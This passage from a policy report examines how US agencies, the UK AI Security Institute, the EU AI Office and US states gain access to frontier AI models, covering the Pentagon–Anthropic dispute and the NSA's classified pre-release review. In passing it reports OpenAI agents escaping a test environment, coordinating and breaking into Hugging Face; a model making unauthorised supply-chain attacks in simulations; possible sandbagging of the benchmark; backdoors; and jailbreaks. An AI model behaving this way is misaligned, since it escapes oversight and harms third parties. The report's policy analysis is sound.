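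This changed which companies the government knew both as a customer and as a tester. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreements with both CAISI and the Pentagon. Anthropic kept its agreement with CAISI but was losing its place on the military's networks. Amazon, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection had classified agreements, but CAISI had not announced them as testing partners.

### The dispute over permitted uses

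In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision.

The Pentagon held that the military decides how to fight, within the law, and that suppliers have no say. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in an operation. The Pentagon argued that a company with such strong objections might train them into the next version of its model without telling anyone. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) supports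 the department on similar grounds, arguing that the military can't be certain of a critical tool if its supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

Anthropic maintained that it knew the limits of its own product. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not foresee. Anthropic's restrictions on these uses had applied throughout the two years in which the Pentagon vetted, cleared and praised the company. They existed only in writing, since Anthropic could not see or block what the military did. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation in question, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic argued in court that the government was punishing it for its public statements.

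On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened otherwise to declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Claude endangers the military and the other that the military cannot do without it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth ordered the supply-chain risk designation.

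The other suppliers' terms make it harder to tell what the Pentagon objected to. NPR reports that OpenAI said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that it later had to amend its agreements. If the final wording gave OpenAI much the same limits, the Pentagon treated two companies with similar terms very differently, but it had a reason to do so if the wording let the military make the final decision.

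### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts have reached opposite results on them. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), the laws are section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which covers defence procurement, and section 4713 of title 41, which covers federal procurement more widely.

On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled that the section 3252 designation was unlawful. The law targets covert sabotage by an adversary, and Lin read it as not covering open disagreement over a contract. Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and had denied it a hearing before the designation. The ruling entitled Anthropic to a permanent injunction and to have the designation set aside. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier in the ordinary way.

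The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the section 4713 designation two to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

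On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued on 20 November that the court probably would, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by then. So in early December 2026, as far as the public record shows, one designation was void and the other in force.

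The restriction in force is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon. The department planned to remove Claude by the end of August but took some weeks longer because so many systems used it, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean report relaying the BBC. The department had stopped using Claude by 5 October. Contractors may not use Claude for Pentagon work but can use it for other customers. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of restrictions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

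### Mythos at the NSA

In April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, after briefing senior officials at several agencies. It later extended access to government partners. News reports cited in Judge Lin's order indicated that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying the model around mid-April. In May several people familiar with the matter told Defense One that the NSA had been testing it.

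The NSA is part of the Defense Department. On 8 April the appeals court had refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, so the NSA was working with Anthropic's most powerful hacking model while the department's finding that Anthropic endangered national security remained in force. Judge Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

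One possible explanation is that an agency studying a model to learn what attackers could do with it doesn't depend on it in the middle of an operation, which is when the Pentagon said it feared Claude might fail or refuse. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the NSA not to have access to the most capable hacking tools. But if officials could separate a risky use from a safe one, they could have written a narrower exclusion. Judge Lin found no sign in the record that the Pentagon had considered any less drastic measure before making the section 3252 designation.

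The NSA was therefore getting to know Anthropic's strongest model while other parts of the department were removing Anthropic's older ones. What it learned is presumably classified, and nothing public indicates that it influenced the designation in either direction. (Nor did the NSA's familiarity spare Anthropic the export-control order that the administration issued against its models in June.)

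### Is the customer the best-informed overseer?

The Pentagon had used Claude for about two years when it made its decision, and no civilian office had comparable experience. If customers make the best overseers, what the Pentagon learned from that use should have shaped its decision.

There is little sign that the Pentagon drew on its own tests of Claude when it designated Anthropic under section 3252. Michael gave the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum, warning of hidden biases, backdoors and a supplier that might disable the model during combat. Judge Lin found nothing in the record about the Pentagon's acceptance tests or why they would miss such problems, and no mention of a supply-chain concern about Anthropic before March 2026. In court, the government stopped arguing that Anthropic could switch off an installed model. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself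 than any other "black box" model, one whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

Law & Crime reports that government lawyers in the appeals case cited the department's "previous experience with petitioner's model" alongside the company's behaviour. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department had sufficient grounds.

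The Pentagon can fairly answer the complaint that it ignored its own tests by pointing out that two years of good service are weak evidence of how the next version will behave, and that tests could miss a backdoor. This weakens the claim that customers know best, because even long use on classified networks doesn't reveal whether a model is trustworthy. The same is true of every other supplier's closed model. The Pentagon singled out Anthropic because it distrusted the company's leaders, an opinion it could have formed without ever running Claude.

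Anthropic also had little chance to answer. Hegseth had warned it of the consequences of refusing the contract terms, but it received the formal determination only on 19 March, after it had sued. Under Pentagon rules, the under secretary for intelligence is supposed to assess supply-chain risks, but Michael wrote this assessment while he was negotiating the contract. He said that a reorganisation had given his office responsibility for AI. Even so, the rule sensibly separates the two jobs, because a negotiator who is losing an argument is badly placed to judge whether the other side is dangerous.

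Customers also look for different things than safety regulators do. Hegseth said the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars". A buyer usually sees a refusal as a defect, while a civilian tester may count the same refusal as a working safeguard. Military users probably know better than anyone how reliable a model is at their own tasks, but those tasks seldom reveal the worst harm it could do.

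### Does dependence make the customer lenient?

The opposite worry, which parts of the Anthropic case fit, is that a government will overlook the faults of a supplier it relies on. A senior official conceded to Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. After declaring Anthropic a danger to national security, the Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using the company's products, then missed the deadline. Reuters' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) cites a source saying the military was using the technology for operations in Iran at the time. If the department had believed sabotage was likely and had a ready alternative, it would hardly have kept using the model in a war.

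But the Pentagon expelled Anthropic within days of a failed negotiation, even though it depended on the company as the only supplier of AI models on its classified systems. The break was over control of the model's use, not a fault in the model. The case shows that a dependent customer can be harsh when its own authority is at stake, but not whether it would act on a safety flaw that didn't get in its way. There is no public example of a dependent customer doing so with a frontier model.

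Weapons buying offers better evidence. In September 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that Lockheed Martin had delivered every F-35 fighter in 2024 late, by an average of 238 days. It also found that the Pentagon's incentive fees had largely failed to get the contractors to deliver on time. The GAO has complained for years that the Pentagon lacks technical data it needs to maintain the aircraft without the manufacturer. The Pentagon knows the F-35's faults in great detail, but it can do little with that knowledge because it can't buy the plane from anyone else.

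AI models are easier to replace than fighter jets. The Pentagon needed about seven months to remove Claude, while a new fighter takes decades to develop. Agencies are therefore probably less dependent on a single AI supplier than on a fighter manufacturer, though that dependence may grow as they build more of their work around a particular model.

In 1983 Congress created a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in the Pentagon because it doubted that the armed services would report honestly on weapons they wanted to buy. The director has access to the services' test data but does not run their programmes, and reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary of Defense. The director can therefore use what the services know as customers without needing the purchase to succeed. But the office depends on the Secretary's goodwill, and Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half in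 May 2025.

The Pentagon's own remedy is to have more suppliers. Michael said in May that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that people with several models can compare their answers, accuracy and speed, and learn that the systems don't all work alike. A department with several good models is also freer to complain about one of them. But it can compare only the models on its networks, which have not included Claude since October.

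## The classified benchmark and the 30-day review before release

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the US government another way to learn about companies' models, in addition to CAISI's agreements and the Pentagon's contracts. The order invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release, and it puts the NSA in charge of a classified test that determines which models qualify. The White House has not published the rules of this review, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from a lawsuit and from unnamed people in companies and government.

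### Section 3, step by step

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", which mostly means how well they can hack. It also called for a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", but did not specify the level.

The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Defense Department. NIST, which houses CAISI, had a consulting role in designing the benchmark but is not among those consulted on this decision. The White House text explicitly gives the director only the job of setting the threshold. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* describes the role as also covering the decision on each model, which seems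 right, since somebody has to make that decision and the order names nobody else. Officials can choose whether to share their assessments, so a company may never learn how its own model scored.

The remaining steps are voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early, partly to help strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The government's 30 days come before these partners get the model, and the partners may get it some time before the public does.

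An earlier draft set the period at 90 days. Trump rejected that version hours before the planned signing, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the shorter period would let developers comply without delaying their releases.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. That statement applies only to section 3, and the order elsewhere preserves the agencies' existing legal powers. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against two Anthropic models. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials kept a model for longer than 30 days.

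| Step | Who decides | Can the developer decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing against the classified benchmark | Government | Not once the model is public |
| Setting the threshold | NSA director | No |
| Labelling a model "covered" | NSA director | No |
| Asking about a model still in development | Developer | Yes |
| Giving the government up to 30 days' access | Developer | Yes |
| Choosing trusted partners | Developer and government | Yes |
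| Getting a licence to release | Nobody | The order requires no licence |

In practice, the NSA can't label an unreleased model without testing it, which normally requires the developer's help. A developer that doesn't cooperate can avoid the label until release, when the NSA can get access like any other customer. The label doesn't forbid anything by itself, but an official finding that a model is a powerful hacking tool could worry customers and give other agencies a reason to act.

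### The framework completed in August

On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been ready by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official would not describe the contents, saying, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them."

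Officials briefed companies the next day. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms as attendees. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) also lists Google. Companies that were not invited received no official information, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, and it was unclear whether allied governments could become trusted partners.

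People briefed on the meetings described some of the rules to reporters. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. It does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". This definition differs considerably from the order, which mentions only hacking ability and not whether a model is open or closed.

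The framework also limits which employees can use a model during the review. The model has to stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. These rules address developers' fear that somebody will steal or leak an unreleased model while the government has it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the planned release.

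The framework leaves open-weight models out of the definition and reportedly also states that nothing in it restricts them once developers have released them. According to Mitchell, officials told companies that they might include open models later. On the day of the briefing, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that the administration wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* reports that he also argued formal regulation would strangle the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours. So the exclusion fits the administration's wider policy, but that doesn't settle who checks these models before release.

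Even among the companies at the meeting, some complained to Mitchell that they had received little guidance, while others thought this was natural for a framework that would change with the technology.

### What has come out since

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four government offices on 1 September. The first release, in mid-September, was 132 pages long and almost entirely blacked out. It revealed little except that two White House technology officials had been involved in the discussions, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). On 30 October the government withheld in full all 30 records it had found in response to a narrowed version of the request.

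The government did supply an index of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly under the exemption for classified national-security information, although a White House official had described it as unclassified in August. Officials may have classified it since, or it may quote parts of the secret threshold. The only record the government pointed to for the programme's legal authority was a draft executive order from May.

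The other 28 records are messages sent to AI labs between 25 June and 17 September that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government was therefore clearing partners more than a month before it finished the framework. It drew the names from confidential customer lists sent to the National Cyber Director's office, so the labs' existing customers seem to have had the best chance of early access and any commercial advantage that comes with it.

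There is still no official list of participating developers. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia are taking part. All six had staff at the August briefing, but their attendance doesn't show that they have submitted models. Nvidia is best known as a developer of open-weight models, and may have nothing to submit while such models are excluded. Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reports that in June the White House was still urging Meta to join a review that OpenAI and Google were already using.

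The evidence about individual models is better. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave it early access to the model 3.5 Flash Cyber. But both cases came before the framework was finished. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a White House pledge on independent audits and internal controls by the end of September. That pledge is separate from the framework, so signing it doesn't show that a company submits models for review.

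In early December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". The article relies on anonymous sources and doesn't name the models or the legal power that officials used. If the article is right, officials have sometimes required companies to get approval through a voluntary review, despite the clause ruling out such a requirement. Companies may go along because they share the government's worries, or because they have seen what it can do with export controls.

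VandeHei also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work. The companies volunteered this information, and a developer that had made the same progress could have kept quiet.

### Which models the review misses

The review gives officials early access to some models but not others, for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous a model is.

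One concern is which companies are included. Three companies commented on the draft, and some others heard about the finished version at a meeting. A developer outside this group may not know how to submit a model, what protections it would get or whether its model would qualify. Axios reports that many companies with less advanced systems will probably be left out. Excluding them is reasonable as long as their models are less advanced, but a small company can catch up with a single release, and the government would then be seeing its work for the first time.

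The rule on open-weight models creates a larger gap. It exempts Chinese developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot AI, which were unlikely to volunteer anyway, but also American ones such as Nvidia and Reflection, which might have. Officials can test these models only after release. The rule is partly defensible because open models have tended to trail the best closed ones, as GLM-5.2 did, so the government has usually seen a given level of hacking ability in a closed model first. But once an open model is released, nobody can withdraw it or keep its safeguards in place. The government may therefore know how dangerous an ability is but be unable to examine the version criminals will find easiest to use before it is released.

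The benchmark measures only hacking, so it misses other dangers. A model that is mediocre at hacking but unusually good at helping someone make a pathogen would fall below the NSA's threshold, and its developer would have no reason under the order to offer it for review. Officials could try to include such a model because the reported definition mentions national security risks in general, but the benchmark would not identify it. CAISI tests for biological risks, but only with companies that have signed agreements with it. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as continuing a shift from broad AI safety towards security against threats such as cyberattacks.

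Requesting near-final versions reduces the risk that officials will test a different model from the one the public gets, but it leaves developers less time to fix serious problems, especially those that require retraining. The maximum review period of 30 calendar days contains about 21 working days, barely more than the EU's guideline of 20. Officials will also learn little about models in early development, and if a company keeps a model for its own use, the review may never start because it depends on a planned release.

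"We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at an intelligence conference in August. He would not say which companies were involved or whether any had provided an unreleased model. Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy on a government network or testing the model's security. The agency would learn very different things from each.

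Giving the NSA the same early access to every developer's models could correct much of the imbalance. However, Kosiba was also talking about getting models for the agency to use. A company might let the government check its model for dangers but hesitate to supply a spy agency with a hacking tool. Foreign developers have more reason to refuse, since their own governments may object to an American intelligence agency examining their models, as Ropes & Gray notes. If they refused, "all the models" would mean, at most, the American ones plus those that foreign companies have already released.

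### Should the rules be secret?

Christopher Koopman, who heads a think tank called the Abundance Institute, objected on the day Trump signed the order that the NSA labels models by a test that developers can neither see nor contest. "You can decline the program," Koopman wrote. "You can't decline the label." (Breaking Defense quotes the post.)

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. As with CAISI's private benchmarks, secrecy keeps developers from training their models on the questions. With the NSA's benchmark, a developer might want a low score, because a high one leads to government involvement. It could train the model to fail those tasks without losing the rest of its hacking ability. Detailed questions and results could also show attackers which techniques work and which models are worth stealing or jailbreaking.

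A secret threshold is harder to defend than secret test questions. If developers knew the exact score, some would probably aim just below it. But the government could describe in general terms the abilities it worries about, such as breaking into a defended company network without human help. Developers could then plan for a review without knowing the questions.

These arguments hardly apply to the procedure. Attackers gain nothing from knowing how long a review lasts, which office a developer should contact or how it can dispute a result. Neil Chilson, Koopman's colleague, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the lawsuit, likewise seeks only the framework's text, the terms, the participants and the criteria for granting access, not the classified benchmark or thresholds.

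The complaint argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, that courts can't review decisions they can't identify, and that excluded companies can't find out why. It also raises the possibility of favouritism, and Protect Democracy points to the administration's earlier treatment of AI companies that refused to drop limits on the use of their technology. None of this proves that officials have applied the framework unfairly. But if they had, a rival developer would have trouble showing it, because outsiders can't check two decisions against the rule meant to govern both.

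Secrecy may also make the tests worse. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and independent investigators published detailed accounts within about six weeks. According to the complaint, safety researchers working on the problem still can't tell whether the federal review tests for this kind of behaviour. They may be duplicating the government's work or leaving a gap they assume it has filled. Outsiders can also catch simple mistakes, such as the wrong answer format that would have lowered GLM-5.2's mathematics scores. If the NSA made a similar error with a closed model, the developer would need to see part of the test set-up to notice it.

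The administration's defenders have justified withholding the framework by citing national security and the fact that the framework is still changing. The second reason is weak because the White House could publish the current version and update it. National security may justify blacking out some passages, such as details of how the government stores unreleased models, but the government told Protect Democracy that it could not separate out any part for release. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on that position by early November. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

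The government could make its decisions easier to challenge without publishing the benchmark. It could let outside assessors with security clearances check the benchmark, or show each developer its own results in a secure room. The second option would help some companies more than others, because a company with classified defence contracts probably already employs people cleared to read the results. A start-up without such staff might learn only that its model had exceeded the threshold.

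## What other governments and US states can see

American agencies may have studied a model for weeks while other governments know little more about it than the public does. Britain tests many of the same models, but only because developers let it, and in September 2026 the White House asked two developers to make Britain wait. The European Union has a legal right to examine models but less experience of doing so. California can require developers to disclose some information, and New York can do the same from January 2027, but neither state's AI law includes a right to test models.

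### What Britain gets by agreement

UK AISI has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. But the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs in July 2026 that it had evaluated all the recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, with access before release, and that no other country outside the United States had such access (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). Narayan said companies cooperate because the institute is good at testing, so a law might add little. That is plausible as long as developers gain from the testing. The institute's skill is less help when a developer decides it has more to lose, and Narayan called the access "very tenuous".

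Some developers give the AI Security Institute access that goes well beyond asking a model questions. According to *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI gave it tools and safeguard details that they don't make public. The institute's list of publications also includes tests of a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and attacks on the monitors that frontier companies run internally, which ordinary customers never see.

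But testers can have deep access and still run out of time. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. UK AISI could not properly test the final version. Charlie Maynard, an MP, raised this at the July hearing and added that the institute had only interim results on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from a compressed testing period. Narayan disputed that the institute had been unable to evaluate the models. Maynard and Narayan may both be right, since the institute did evaluate GPT-5.5 but could not properly check OpenAI's fix.

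Britain's access also varies by company. Microsoft announced agreements with UK AISI and CAISI on the same day in May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the American work is on shared methods and data for adversarial testing, while the British work covers dangerous abilities, safeguards, and how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. The two governments may therefore learn different things about Microsoft's models.

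The public can't tell whether UK AISI has any early access to xAI's or Meta's models. In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given it the kind of access that Google DeepMind gave for Gemini 3. The government declined to answer, citing commercial and security sensitivities, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows. It gave the same reason in March when it declined to say what it knew about xAI's Grok. CAISI has an agreement with xAI, so the US government may know much more about Grok than the UK government does, but nobody outside the two governments and xAI can check.

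UK AISI, much like CAISI, tests Chinese open-weight models after their release. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

Britain is more open than the United States about what it finds in American models. UK AISI has published evaluations of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, naming each model. US officials examined GPT-6 Astra before its release, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that they had not asked for any changes, according to The Next Web (2026). On 28 September UK AISI reported that in simulations the model made unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Brockman's remark doesn't show whether US officials saw the same behaviour and decided that it didn't call for changes, or didn't test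 for it.

### The White House asks to go first

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only, and UK AISI was not among them. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that this was the first Anthropic model the institute had not been given before release. Comparable American organisations did get access.

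On 24 September, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and gave "Because they're American companies" as a reason. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

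Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request. It declined to comment to Politico, but had said in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy had not previously stopped Britain from getting access to Anthropic's models before release. In June a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with early access to Mythos and Fable, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). American testers may have gone first each time and finished early enough for Britain to test the models before release.

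There is a reasonable case for a short delay. A model that is good at hacking can find holes in American networks, and each extra organisation that holds it early is another place somebody could steal it from. But a delay also deprives the United States of useful testing. UK AISI is much better funded than CAISI, and its testers had already found a serious jailbreak in an American model. If Britain has to wait until after release, its testers can't help the developer fix flaws before the public gets the model.

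The delay was short. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor the White House had responded to Reuters when the story ran. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the reversal restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and followed lobbying by Narayan. Butcher calls the original step an order, while Politico called it a request. None of these accounts mentions a law that would have forced the companies to comply.

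In July, Oxford researchers had warned MPs that Britain could not count on continued access to the most advanced systems, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Narayan has not ruled out a law on testing, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Such a law could make early access a condition of selling a model in Britain. However, it would not stop Washington from asking a company to withhold the model, and the company might launch later in Britain.

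### The European Union's legal right

The European Commission can require access without the developer's agreement. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand a general-purpose model's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess the developer's compliance. If that information isn't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Office can request access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code.

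A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require the developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply, and the developer can challenge the decision in court. The June order in the United States gives developers none of these rights.

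Developers' duties under these rules began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would delay the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems but not this enforcement date. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025.

By early December 2026 the powers were only four months old, and it isn't clear whether the AI Office has used them. A lack of public reports would be weak evidence of inactivity, because requests for information need not become public and the Act allows the Office to begin with an informal dialogue. The Commission's January 2026 investigation of Grok used a different law, the Digital Services Act.

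For now, the Office probably learns most from the code of practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the Act. When the Commission published the list of signatories in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral had signed the whole code. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta had refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list.

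Under the safety chapter, developers of the most capable models send the Office a report on each model, covering their risk assessment, test results and safeguards, normally by the time the model goes on the European market. They also have to report serious incidents, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Meta and the Chinese developers still have to obey the Act if they offer general-purpose models in Europe. The Commission's guidelines warn that companies outside the code may get more requests for information and access, because the Office will know less about how they comply. The extra requests are a sensible way to make up for that. By contrast, an American developer that stays out of the June order's review is likely to get less scrutiny before release.

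The Act has gaps too. It applies to models that developers place on the EU market, so the Office would have had a weak claim to examine Mythos 5.1 while only American organisations could use it. The Act also exempts AI systems used only for military or national-security purposes, and this exemption would probably cover versions like Claude Gov.

Even where the law is clear, the Office needs staff who can use it. It had about 125 staff in 2025, many of them working on research funding, health care and other parts of the Act. That year the Commission offered outside organisations about €9 million in contracts to help it assess dangers such as hacking and weapons. UK AISI's budget is around $80 million a year, and according to Stan, Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. If both received the same model, UK AISI would probably find more than the Office.

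Security clearances also matter, because testers often need secret information about real threats to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous. UK AISI passes its findings to Britain's security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, so it has contact with people who know those threats. The Commission has some staff with clearances but no intelligence service, so it relies on what member states choose to share. It also can't see the NSA's classified benchmark unless the United States lets it. The Commission's advantage is that the White House can't revoke a European legal duty, although it could press Brussels not to enforce it.

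### What developers must tell California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires AI developers to disclose documents but does not give the state access to their models. It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model and say how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

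The state also receives some information that the public doesn't. Large developers send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The federal review may never cover those models, so California may learn of a possible danger that the NSA hasn't examined, though only from the developer's own account.

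Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow and mostly requires that somebody has been hurt or that a catastrophic risk has come about. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it. A break-in by AI agents that cost a company money but injured nobody might not count.

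New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows much the same pattern. Its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours, and it sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. That office could build some expertise of its own, but the law doesn't entitle it to test models either.

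Both states therefore depend on how well developers examine themselves. A careful company will find more risks to describe than a careless one, and officials who can't test the models will have trouble telling a safe model from a poorly examined one.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI because its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

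California has no testing body like CAISI, but it could draw on an unusual amount of public evidence. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. According to eWEEK, it said its models had exploited an unknown flaw in the test set-up, reached the internet and combined weaknesses in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. In August, the independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The state may have learned more from OpenAI's confidential filings under SB 53.

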